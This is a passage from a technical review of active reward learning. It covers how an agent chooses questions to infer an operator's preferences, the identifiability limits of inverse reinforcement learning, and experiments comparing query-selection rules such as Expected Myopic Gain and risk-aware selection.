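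A robot can also act out its question. Cakmak and Thomaz first studied how people do this by having 12 people learn tasks from videos and ask whatever they liked. On average, 62 percent of each person's questions involved handling the objects or gesturing at them, and the figure was higher for tasks that depended on a particular movement, which is hard to describe in words. Their robot, Simon, did the same. To ask whether the height of the bottle mattered, it held the bottle at several heights, so people didn't have to interpret coordinates. For the same reason, it moved its hand to the starting position before asking for a demonstration. A vehicle has fewer options because it cannot, for example, drive to a flooded bridge just to ask what the operator would do there.

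Even when a picture shows a real state, it may not be enough for a person to answer the question. *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance* (Cai and Mostofi, 2016) considers a surveillance robot that can send images to a remote operator a limited number of times. In some images, people cannot find what the robot is asking about. Cai and Mostofi showed images to online workers, recorded how often they found the person in each one, and trained a program to predict this success rate for new images. The robot uses the prediction to decide whether to ask, move to get a better view, or rely on its own judgment. Its questions are about facts, but the method would also suit preference queries, because an agent comparing the value of two questions needs an estimate of the operator's reliability on each one rather than a fixed assumption.

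The agent can also improve the answer by adding information to its question. Cakmak and Thomaz cite earlier experiments in which this made people's answers more accurate. In the most recent work on this, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot works out which aspects of a task the person's demonstrations left unclear. It tells the person that it is unsure about those aspects and asks them to focus on them while comparing two movements. In the user study, these explanations significantly improved the reward function that the robot learned, and they helped more when the robot also chose its questions based on what was unclear.

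However, the instruction changes what the answer means, because the robot's choice model assumes that the person follows the instruction and ignores everything else. If someone is asked to think only about the distance to a person but rejects a movement because it would spill the coffee, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about distance.

The results in *CRED* suggest that people can answer questions about imaginary surroundings when a program designs those surroundings well. In the tabletop task, the rewards learned from such questions had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other ways of generating questions. People's answers about the designed scenes were therefore good enough to learn from. All three methods used comparison queries, so the results do not show how well the same people would have done if the robot had asked them to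 name an action or rate an outcome.

An imaginary action query probably requires the operator to imagine more than an imaginary reward query does. To say which road they would take, the operator needs every fact that would affect the choice, such as how deep the mud is, how long the detour takes, and whether it is getting dark. If the agent doesn't mention the light and the operator pictures dusk, they may choose the dry road because they dislike driving in the dark, and the agent will attribute the choice to the mud. An operator who rates mud has less to fill in, though they may still wonder what the trip is for. At a real fork, the operator can look around, or at least use the vehicle's cameras, which removes much of this disadvantage.

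## What an answer reveals about what the operator wants

An operator's answer only states which road they would take, even if they picture the fork correctly and answer with care. The agent still has to work out what they want, because operators with different wants can choose the same road. The choice can also come from a false belief about the road or a habit the operator would rather not have.

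### Many rewards fit the same answers

Adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not change which road is best, provided that the roads take the same number of steps. Doubling every reward does not change it either. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the operator's answers as doubling the noise parameter α, so we cannot tell from the answers whether the operator feels strongly or chooses carefully.

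*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an agent using the wrong α in this model would still rank all policies correctly if it knew exactly how often the operator would choose each action. Its estimates of the rewards would be too large or too small by a constant factor, which doesn't change the ranking. After only one or two answers, though, a wrong α can mislead the agent.

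*Reward shaping* is a less obvious change. The agent gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and replaces the reward r for a step with

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose mud has a potential of 10, everything else has a potential of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Driving into the mud then adds 9 to the reward, and driving out one step later subtracts 10. Discounted by one step, that 10 becomes 9, so the two changes cancel. The same roads are best under the old and new reward functions, so an operator with either one would give the same answers, even though the new one seems to describe someone who enjoys entering mud.

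Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much ambiguity is left when the agent knows the operator's whole policy, including how often they pick each action. The agent can choose any number for the total future value of each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those numbers and the policy. With ten states, three actions and rewards that can depend on both, there are 30 unknown rewards, and the policy leaves ten numbers free. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that an agent cannot learn anything from behaviour about rewards for events that never occur. Hypothetical action queries have an advantage over watching the operator here, because the agent can ask what the operator would do at a flooded bridge that neither of them will ever reach.

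This ambiguity is mostly harmless while the agent's surroundings stay the same. Skalse and Abate find that it is low if the agent assumes a noisy operator and uses the rewards in the environment where it learned them. It is larger if the agent assumes an operator who never errs, because the answer "dry road" then shows which road is better but not by how much. The agent also does not always need to remove the ambiguity. Bajgar and colleagues point out that it may have no reason to ask more about two actions once it knows which is better.

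### When the surroundings change

The muddy road might leave the vehicle stuck one time in ten. Two operators could both value that road at 8 on average, and the dry road at 6, for different reasons:

| | Value of getting through | Value of getting stuck | Average if 10% get stuck | Average if 50% get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates getting stuck | 10 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| Does not mind | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

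The agent can't tell the two operators apart however many questions it asks about this fork, because the response model depends only on the averages. If rain then raises the chance of getting stuck to one half, one operator now wants the dry road and the other still wants the muddy one, but the agent doesn't know which operator it has.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the discount factor or any transition probability differs between the environment where the agent learned the rewards and the one where it uses them, maximising those rewards is no longer guaranteed to produce good behaviour. In the shaping example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the discounted size of the later penalty from 9 to 9.9, so the two amounts no longer cancel.

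The proof covers all changes, even very small ones, because it allows rewards of any size. An operator who values getting through at 120 and getting stuck at −1,000 also averages 8 on the original road, and one extra percentage point of risk lowers that average to −3.2. If the agent knows that both values lie between −10 and 10, the same extra risk can lower the average by at most 0.2. A sensible prior therefore removes much of the danger from small changes, but it does not help with a change as large as the rain.

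One remedy is to ask about different surroundings: "Suppose half the vehicles on the muddy road got stuck. Which way would you go?" Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner free to choose any transition probabilities can recover the rewards as fully as is theoretically possible, and that the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. More often the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether such a set is enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. They also show that no number of experts is enough when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. An operator's choice of road cannot reveal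 that they dislike rain itself, but an agent that cannot affect the weather does not need to know that.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend the point to other kinds of feedback. They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves the rewards ambiguous if another environment offers contrasts that the first lacks. For example, if every road in one district is equally steep, neither demonstrations nor route comparisons there will show how the operator feels about hills.

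They then tested a teaching program on 50 simulated grids that shared one reward function but had different layouts. The program first chose the grids that together revealed the most about the rewards, then the feedback to give in each. Ten grids were held back for testing. Agents taught this way lost no reward on these unseen grids, whichever of four kinds of feedback they received. Agents that received the same amount of feedback at random did worse every time, although their feedback came from slightly more grids on average. The simulated teacher knew the true rewards and never made a mistake, so these results show what good feedback could achieve but don't show whether people would provide it.

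In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses where a simulated expert will demonstrate. Across 100 random mazes, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations in well-chosen mazes as from 100 in mazes taken in turn. The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that none of the ordinary squares was better than any other.

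The advantage of inferring rewards over copying actions, that rewards carry over better to new environments, seems to depend on having asked the operator in varied enough surroundings. In one test by Villin and colleagues on 1,000 unseen environments, a learner that inferred rewards from demonstrations in a single environment had a worst-case loss of 18.2, compared with 15.1 for one that copied the expert from a single environment. When the demonstrations came from ten varied environments, the loss from inferring rewards fell to about 3. Villin and colleagues also prove that part of the loss can remain however many demonstrations the learner sees, because some new environments depend on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

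### What the operator believes

An operator who wrongly thinks the muddy road is blocked will say "dry road" whether or not they mind mud. With the usual settings (even prior odds and α = 0.5), the agent will then be 77 percent sure that mud is harmful. Asking again makes matters worse, because the agent treats repeated answers as independent and is 97 percent sure after three.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh avoided this problem by assuming that the agent fully knows how the operator thinks the world works. Such an agent would know that the operator values the muddy road at 0, like any blocked road. Both kinds of operator would then say "dry road" with probability 0.95, so the agent would learn nothing from the answer and its belief would stay at 0.50.

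A more realistic agent might allow some chance, say one in five, that the operator mistakenly believes the muddy road is blocked. One answer of "dry road" then raises the probability of harm to 0.69 instead of 0.77, and three raise it to 0.79 instead of 0.97. The answer "muddy road" has almost the same effect as before (0.85 instead of 0.86 for "harmless"), because people seldom choose a road they think is blocked. The agent could also ask, "Do you think the muddy road is open?" This may be the most useful question available, even though it is about neither actions nor rewards.

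The agent can also be the one that misunderstands the environment. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that can take several paths, each leading to a different object. A human adviser recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The adviser would rather have the treasure but knows that it is very hard to reach. An agent that does not know this may conclude that people prefer carrots. The agent has to explore the paths before it can interpret the advice.

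Lindner and colleagues also calculate that an error in the transition probabilities affects the rewards in proportion to the value of the states the action might lead to. Misjudging the chance of getting stuck by five percentage points therefore has a hundred times as much effect if those states are worth 100 rather than 1.

### Separating wants from mistakes

False beliefs are only one kind of systematic error. People also look too few steps ahead, give in to temptation and let irrelevant numbers sway them. An agent could try to learn about both these errors and the operator's rewards from the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

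They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. An operator who always says "dry road" at muddy forks might be

- a competent planner who dislikes mud;
- someone with no preferences at all, whose planner produces "dry road" regardless of the rewards;
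- someone who looks only one step ahead and whose only reward is for saying "dry road" at muddy forks;
- someone who loves mud and reliably does the opposite of what would get them what they want.

An agent that accepted the second account would have no reason to prefer either road. If it accepted the third, it would copy the operator, including the mistakes, and if it accepted the fourth, it would head for the mud. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the operator would do in every state, so more action queries cannot help. Asking in more environments cannot help either, which makes this ambiguity worse than the one about getting stuck. Citing an earlier theorem, they add that whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

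Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the competent planner over the other three accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards together. Running the planner on the rewards produces the behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The second and third accounts add only a line or two to that description, so they are among the simplest possible. The fourth is the first with both the planner and the rewards reversed, so it is about as simple as the first.

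A realistic account of a person, by contrast, has to specify many biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic account must be longer than the others. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the reversed account alone would be enough to cause trouble.

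The response model avoids the problem by assuming that α is positive, which means that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. If the agent set α to −0.5 instead of 0.5, the answer "dry road" would lead it to assign probability 0.86 to mud being harmless. No answer about roads shows that α is positive, and people believe this because of what they already think about other people. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs like this *normative assumptions*, and they hope that a few weak ones will be enough. Their argument is therefore best read as showing that an agent needs such assumptions. Since nobody proposes to build an agent without any, a more practical question is how much damage a slightly wrong assumption does.

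Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that someone could construct a tiny bias that leads to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They find that none of the standard models guarantees a small error in the rewards when the operator's behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts. However, they note that their proof relies on unlikely operators who hardly care about anything. Misreading someone who barely minds either road also does them little harm. Their result about the agent's assumptions about its environment is harder to dismiss. If the agent interprets the answers using slightly wrong transition probabilities or a slightly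 wrong discount factor, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Designers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily.

Simulations suggest that modelling a person's irrationality wrongly does far more harm to reward inference than the irrationality itself. In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues (2021) compared agents that knew how a simulated person was irrational with agents that assumed ordinary noisy choice. They found that some kinds of irrationality made the rewards easier to infer when the agent modelled them correctly. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead takes a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. An agent that assumes noisy choice concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

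Better models would help, and one way to get them is to learn them from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program on behaviour for which the rewards are already known, so that it learns how the two are linked, including any errors in the behaviour. This avoids the impossibility argument because the known rewards are extra information. But somebody has to supply those rewards, which for real people presumably means asking them what they want. Skalse and Abate report that an earlier attempt to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps had significant practical difficulties.

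### Wanting a machine to drive differently

Even if we knew exactly why people drive as they do, we might not know how a car should drive them. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers in simulated autonomous cars that used four driving styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell the students that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering. After each of four driving tasks, the students rated every style on how much they would want it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving.

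The researchers scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through turns. On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. But on each task, between 80 and 93 percent preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and between 46 and 67 percent were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

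The evidence for a general preference for caution is fairly weak. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another, where students changed lanes behind a slow car, they preferred a less defensive style on average than their own. One student, riding in a car that copied their own driving, complained that it "gave a lot of room, more than I would have". The statistical test also seems to count each student's four tasks as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The simulator did not move, so passengers may have misjudged speed. The finding that people do not recognise their own driving looks more solid.

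This is a problem for the goal Cohn and colleagues gave their agent, which was to mimic the operator driving by remote control. An agent that mimicked these students perfectly would often have driven in a way they did not want. Basu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are not enough, because people who can show how they drive may still be unable to show how they want a car to drive them.

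Action queries may suffer less from this problem than demonstrations do. People who answer "What would you do?" in words describe how they believe they drive, which in this study was close to how they wanted to be driven. This is speculative, since Basu and colleagues did not ask the students to name actions. A simpler precaution is to ask "What should I do?" instead, which also allows for people wanting different things as passengers than as drivers. The agent would then no longer be asking operators to predict their own behaviour, although the response model can interpret the answer in the same way.

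### What ratings and comparisons reveal

A rating can settle some questions that an action leaves open. If an operator rates getting stuck at 1 out of 10, the agent learns which row of the earlier table they belong to, and it can still use the rating after the rain. The operator can give this rating without knowing whether the road is open. In the driving study, passengers' ratings also revealed preferences that their driving had not, although Basu and colleagues took those ratings as the true preferences and had nothing to check them against.

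But giving a rating is also a kind of behaviour, and interpreting it requires the normative assumption that people know what they want and report it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as question order. The social security experiment is also more worrying for ratings than for action queries, because its participants had to give a number. An agent that mentions a recent score of 9 just before asking about mud might get a higher rating.

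Comparisons have advantages too. An operator who watches two complete trips can see that the muddy road is open, so a false belief about it won't affect their answer. The agent also knows which options the operator was choosing between. With an action query it has to guess, and an operator who did not realise that the vehicle could turn round will seem to have rejected that option. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about the available options sometimes led to catastrophic errors.

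Preferences between short clips also depend on the viewer's beliefs, because the viewer has to imagine what happens next. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age. Similarly, a viewer might prefer a clip that ends with the vehicle entering the mud because the short road lies beyond it. Since the usual choice model ignores what happens after the clip, the agent will learn that mud is good in itself, much as an Enduro agent might learn to value being close to other cars. The paper shows that confusing reward with future value in this way can lead to severe misalignment.

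The agent can also be wrong about what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers an agent that cannot observe the state directly and has to estimate it. People judge what actually happened in each clip, but the agent links their judgments to its own estimate of what happened, so errors in the estimate carry over into the rewards it learns. An agent that learns from comparisons therefore still needs an accurate model of the world.

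People also overlook things. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that when some evaluators pay more attention than others, the standard model can learn the wrong rewards even with unlimited data. Suppose a muddy trip is quicker than a dry one. It is 2 points worse for viewers who notice the mud, but seems 2 points better to those who miss it. The choice model predicts that 12 percent of viewers who notice the mud and 88 percent of those who miss it will prefer the muddy trip. If only 40 percent of viewers notice the mud, 58 percent of all answers will favour the muddy trip, and collecting more answers will only make the agent more certain that it is better.

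Larian and colleagues measured how many candidate reward functions each kind of feedback left possible in one simulated environment, assuming people answered perfectly. With up to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one showed that the chosen action was better than every alternative in each state along the way. Comparisons nearly caught up after 15 or 20 answers. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

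Larian and colleagues did not test single action queries, but their reasoning also applies to such queries. When an operator names the best of three actions, the agent learns that it is better than each of the other two, which is two facts, while a comparison between two trips gives the agent one. Action queries could therefore be a good choice when the agent can ask only a few questions. However, an operator who never errs and always names the dry road will never reveal whether they would rather drive through mud or through a flood. The agent will need to know that if the dry road closes. It can find out by asking the operator to compare the other two roads, or by asking what they would do at a fork with no dry road.

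## Which situations to ask about

An agent can learn from a fork with no dry road only if it asks about one, and there are usually far too many possible states to ask about them all. Even a small simulated grid can have hundreds of states, and the simulated highway has infinitely many. Action queries are therefore worth asking only if the agent can learn most of what it needs to know from a few well-chosen ones.

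### Asking where the operator's choice is most uncertain

In 2009 Lopes and colleagues proposed that the agent ask about the state where it is least sure what the operator would do. This differs from being unsure about rewards, because in a state with only one available action, the agent knows what the operator would do even if it knows nothing about the operator's rewards.

To apply this uncertainty rule, the agent first works out the best policy for each candidate reward function. Each policy gives every action in a state a probability: 1 for the best action and 0 for the others, or equal shares if several actions tie. The agent then divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, say ten of equal width. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of all the candidates whose figure falls in interval k, and calls the total μₖ. The *entropy* of these totals measures how much the candidates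 disagree:

H = −Σ μₖ log₂ μₖ

The entropy is 0 when all the candidates fall in one interval and 1 when they split evenly between two. The agent averages it over the actions and asks about the state with the highest average.

At the fork, one candidate gives the muddy road a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, so the entropy is 1 when the two candidates are equally likely. If the agent becomes 90 percent sure that mud is harmless, the entropy falls to 0.47. If the two roads were equally good whatever the operator wanted, both candidates would give each road a probability of one half, so the entropy would be 0 and the agent would not ask.

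In the simplest test by Lopes and colleagues, 21 states lie in a row and the operator always moves towards the best spot. The agent started with the operator's actions at the three states nearest each end, which left 16 gaps where the operator might switch from moving right to moving left. It found the correct gap after asking about four states, the same number of questions needed to narrow 16 possibilities to one by repeated halving.

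On a 15 by 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, the agent needed about a third as many answers as one that asked at random. But on a 10 by 10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward, the agent's rule for choosing questions had no apparent advantage over asking at random. Lopes and colleagues explain that, in that case, an answer about one square gives the agent too little information about what the operator would do in the others.

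A few action queries are enough only if someone has already described the states in terms of things the operator cares about, such as mud or tailgating. One answer about mud helps at every muddy fork because the agent assumes that the operator feels the same way about mud everywhere. If the operator's feelings about each stretch of road were unrelated, the agent might have to ask about every stretch it planned to use.

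### Asking where the answer would help most

The uncertainty rule also ignores how much the choice matters. Suppose the journey ends at a car park with one space in the sun and one in the shade. The operator prefers one by only 0.1, and the agent has no idea which, so the entropy is 1. At the fork, the agent is already 70 percent sure that mud is harmful, so the entropy is 0.88, and under the uncertainty rule it asks about parking. If the operator never makes mistakes, that answer is worth 0.05 on average, while an answer about the fork is worth 0.6.

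Cohn and colleagues avoided this problem in 2011 by applying Expected Myopic Gain to action queries. For each state it could ask about, the agent calculates the expected gain over all the actions the operator might name, then asks about the state where that gain is highest. The agent measures every gain from its current state, so a question about a distant state is worth little unless the agent is likely to go there and what happens there matters.

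To calculate a gain, the agent needs its best policy after each answer. It can find this by planning with the average reward function, because only the rewards are unknown. The value of a policy is a sum of discounted rewards, each weighted by the probability of being in that state at that time. Those probabilities depend on the transitions, which the agent knows, and are the same for every candidate reward function. Averaging the policy's value over the candidates therefore gives the same result as averaging the rewards first:

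Σ P(r) V(policy, r) = V(policy, r̄), where r̄ = Σ P(r) r

This shortcut fails when the transitions are unknown. Suppose a vehicle has to cross two muddy stretches, and the agent thinks the local mud is equally likely to always let vehicles through or always trap them. The vehicle then has a one in two chance of crossing both stretches. Planning with an average chance of one half at each stretch would wrongly give one in four.

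The agent also has to average the reward functions themselves, not their parameters. If the goal is equally likely to be at the east or west end of a grid, the average reward function has half the goal's reward at each end. Averaging the goal's position would put the full reward in the middle, where the goal never is.

Even with the shortcut, the agent has to make a new plan for every possible answer to every question. On a grid with 441 states and four actions, that means 1,764 plans to choose one question. The uncertainty rule requires only the best policy for each original candidate, and the agent can calculate these policies once and store them.

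### The 2011 experiments

Cohn and colleagues compared the two rules on such a grid, 21 squares by 21, taken from earlier work by Lopes and colleagues. The grid had two sources of reward, and the reward from each faded with distance. Each source could be a goal, with positive reward, or a puddle, with negative reward, and could be in any of 25 positions, which gave 25 × 25 × 2 × 2, or 2,500, candidate reward functions. A program simulated the operator, answering every question with the best action for the true rewards. The agent asked up to five questions, and the researchers measured its policy loss after each one.

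They ran the test with four discount factors. The second column of the table gives the weight of a reward 40 steps away, which is the distance between opposite corners of the grid.

| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 40 steps away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost nothing | Expected Myopic Gain did better throughout; the uncertainty rule was about as good as random questions |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | Expected Myopic Gain did better, including on questions 2 to 4 |
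| 0.99 | 67% | Expected Myopic Gain did better at first, but the uncertainty rule did better after questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | 96% | Expected Myopic Gain did better again |

Expected Myopic Gain had the best average result after one question in all four tests, as expected from the proof for single questions. With a low discount factor, only the rewards near the starting square matter, so the agent using Expected Myopic Gain asked about states near the start. The uncertainty rule did not account for this, so the agent using it asked about decisions that came too late to matter.

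Expected Myopic Gain can lose to the uncertainty rule, as it did at 0.99, because it evaluates each question as if it were the last. Five questions chosen this way may each be good but not make the best set of five. Cohn and colleagues expected the uncertainty rule to do better still at 0.999, but it did not. At that setting the agent collects reward at the goal for so long that brushing past a puddle on the way hardly matters. With Expected Myopic Gain, the agent concentrated its questions on the exact location of the goal, while with the uncertainty rule it spread them between the goal and the puddle.

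The second test used the simulated highway, with 1,000 candidate reward functions. The agent asked its questions before it started driving, so the researchers averaged its policy loss over possible starting states. The agent could not consider every state, so it drew some at random and chose the best question among them. The number it could consider depended on its computing time, and the uncertainty rule evaluated a question about 200 times faster than Expected Myopic Gain did.

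When the agent could ask one question and had less than about three seconds to choose it, the uncertainty rule found a better question than Expected Myopic Gain. With more time, Expected Myopic Gain found the better one. Extra time did not help the uncertainty rule. The agent could search hundreds more states and find ones where the operator's choice was even less certain, but the answers were no more useful.

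Cohn and colleagues therefore combined the two rules in a hybrid. The agent drew 16 states at random, ranked them by uncertainty, and evaluated them in that order with Expected Myopic Gain until time ran out. The hybrid did at least as well as either rule alone at every time limit.

They also tested series of up to seven questions, with about two seconds to choose each one. In that time the agent could evaluate 400 states for uncertainty or two with Expected Myopic Gain, and the uncertainty rule did better. The hybrid, which picked the two most uncertain of 16 states and then chose between them with Expected Myopic Gain, beat both and took only about 4 percent longer than evaluating two random states. Expected Myopic Gain overtook the hybrid only when it had twice as much time, enough to evaluate four states, and even then only after the first two questions.

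Computers are much faster now, so the three-second threshold is out of date, but the trade-off remains wherever planning takes a lot of computation. The simulated operator is a more serious limitation because it answered every question in the same way, however strange the situation. A person might find some of the selected situations confusing, and neither rule accounts for this.

In the 2016 thesis, Cohn gives a theoretical reason for using uncertainty as a stand-in for value. If H is the highest entropy in any state, calculated here from the probability that each action is best and with natural logarithms, then the agent's expected loss is at most

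(1 − e^(−H)) × (number of candidates) × (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

When H reaches 0, so does the loss. But with 2,500 candidates, the theorem's limit on the loss is lower than the largest possible loss only when H is below about 0.0004, when the agent has almost nothing left to learn. The theorem shows that removing all the uncertainty would be enough, but it gives little reason to think that the most uncertain state is the best place to start. The hybrid's success is better evidence that uncertainty is a useful first filter.

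### Asking where the agent could go most wrong

An agent that judges questions by their average benefit may neglect a small chance of a very bad outcome. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead have the agent ask about situations where its current policy could do the most harm. In their example, a person shows a robot how to put a vase in the middle of a table. The person might want the vase in the middle, anywhere on the table, or next to a particular cup, and a robot that guesses wrong may not find out until someone moves the cup.

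Their agent takes the policy that is best under the most probable reward function. It then samples many reward functions according to their probabilities and calculates how much the policy would lose under each one, starting from each state. For each state, it finds the 95th percentile of these losses, known as the *value at risk*. It asks about the state where this figure is highest, and stops when the figure is below a chosen limit in every state. The designer can set the limit as a percentage, for example by requiring the policy to come within 5 percent of the best possible value. Such a limit is a more meaningful stopping point than a given amount of entropy.

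Suppose the agent at the fork is 90 percent sure that mud is harmless and plans to drive through it. It would lose nothing in 90 percent of cases and 4 in the rest, so its value at risk is 4. If it were 96 percent sure, its value at risk would be 0, and it would not ask. This would be true even if it lost the vehicle in the remaining 4 percent of cases, because the 95th percentile does not depend on the losses beyond it. This is awkward for a rule meant to prevent disasters, though a designer can choose a higher percentile.

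Brown and colleagues give an example where the uncertainty rule wastes a question. On a small coloured grid, an agent starting near the right-hand edge has to cross a blue square whichever way it goes. Under the uncertainty rule, it still asks a second question next to a blue square, whereas under the risk rule it asks next to a yellow square, which it could avoid.

On grids of 64 squares with 48 features, the risk rule reduced policy loss faster than the uncertainty rule or random questions. In another simulated grid, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the risk rule to bring the worst-case loss close to zero. The researchers also drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway themselves, but only to show which situations the agent would ask about. As they gave it more demonstrations, it asked about rarer situations. They considered Expected Myopic Gain too slow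 for robots that must choose questions in real time and left it out of their tests, so it is unclear whether it or the risk rule chooses better questions.

### How these rules can fail

Bajgar and colleagues constructed cases where the earlier rules choose badly. Their example for the risk rule has two successive decisions. The agent gains or loses 2 at the first and 10 at the second, but does not know which action is the good one in either case. The risk is highest at the first decision, because an agent that starts there faces both, so the agent asks about that one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces the expected loss, averaged over starting at either decision, from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the second would reduce it to 1.

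Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which the uncertainty rule makes the agent ask a question that could not change its behaviour. The example has two states with two actions each. In the first, the agent already knows the best action, which is worth either 5 or 7, while the alternative is worth 1. In the second, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 2, so the best action is in doubt. They apply the rule to the probabilities with which a noisy operator would choose each action. The entropy is 1 for the first state and 0.86 for the second, so the agent would ask about the first.

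The rule as Lopes and colleagues defined it handles this example correctly. With the example's noise parameter of 2, the operator picks the known best action with probability 0.9997 or 0.99999. If the agent divides the range of probabilities into ten intervals, both figures fall in the top one, so the entropy is 0 and the agent asks the useful question. But the rule fails when the differences in value are smaller. If the best action were worth 1.5 or 2, the probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.88, which fall in different intervals, and the agent would ask the useless question.

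The most dramatic failure came from a rule for requesting whole demonstrations, which Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023. Their agent predicts how likely the operator is to take each action, then requests a demonstration starting where it expects the operator's actions to be hardest to predict. But an action can be hard to predict because two options are equally good, and more demonstrations won't change that. Bajgar and colleagues tested the rule on a six-by-six grid with mud, water, lava and a "jail" square with no exit. Every action in jail has the same result, so a noisy operator chooses among them at random. The agent requested a demonstration from the jail square every time and learned nothing useful.

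The uncertainty rule of Lopes and colleagues does not keep asking about jail, because every candidate assigns the same probability to all actions there. Being unsure what the operator wants is different from knowing that the operator has no preference. Expected Myopic Gain handles both cases correctly, since no answer about jail could improve the agent's policy.

### A criterion with a guarantee

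Bajgar and colleagues wanted a rule that would guarantee a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) policy, meaning one that, with probability at least 1 − δ, loses less than ε compared with the best policy. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the agent must be at least 90 percent sure that its policy loses less than 0.1.

Bajgar and colleagues show that an agent can miss useful questions if it asks whatever would tell it most about its total loss. Suppose an agent has a safe action worth 0 and two others, one worth 50 and one worth −100, but does not know which of the two is which. It takes the safe action, knowing that it loses 50 compared with the best action. Asking would tell it nothing new about the size of its loss, so it doesn't ask, even though the answer would gain it 50.

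They therefore look at each alternative action separately. For every state and action, the agent asks itself how much better that action would be than the one it plans to take. It sorts the answer into three categories:

- no better, so the planned action is correct;
- better by less than ε(1 − γ), so the planned action is approximately correct;
- better by at least ε(1 − γ), so the planned action is not correct.

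The factor (1 − γ) is there because small losses add up. With γ at 0.9, an agent that loses 0.01 at every step loses 0.1 in total.

The agent then asks the question it expects to reveal the most about which categories apply. This criterion is called PAC-EIG, where EIG stands for expected information gain. In the example with the safe action, the agent does not know which of the other two actions belongs in the third category, so it asks.

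The proof of the guarantee has three steps. If no policy meets the standard yet, then in some state the agent's planned action has a real chance of being significantly worse than another. A noisy operator would behave differently there depending on which action was better, so an answer from that state provides at least a minimum amount of information. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it must reach the standard after a finite expected number of questions.

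That number can be enormous. In the revised version of the paper, the limit is

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| ÷ (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, β is the noise parameter and h is at most 1.1 × |S||A|(|A| − 1). For a 10 by 10 grid with five actions and the settings used in the experiments, this comes to about nine trillion questions. The theorem shows that the agent will not get stuck, as it can in jail, but it says almost nothing about how many questions an operator would have to answer.

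The experiments are more encouraging. On a 10 by 10 grid with a random reward in every square and only two possible starting squares, the best version of the criterion met the standard and reached zero loss after about 50 single-action questions. The risk rule and a rule based on information about the rewards themselves still had losses at that point. These results are averages over 16 random grids with a simulated noisy operator.

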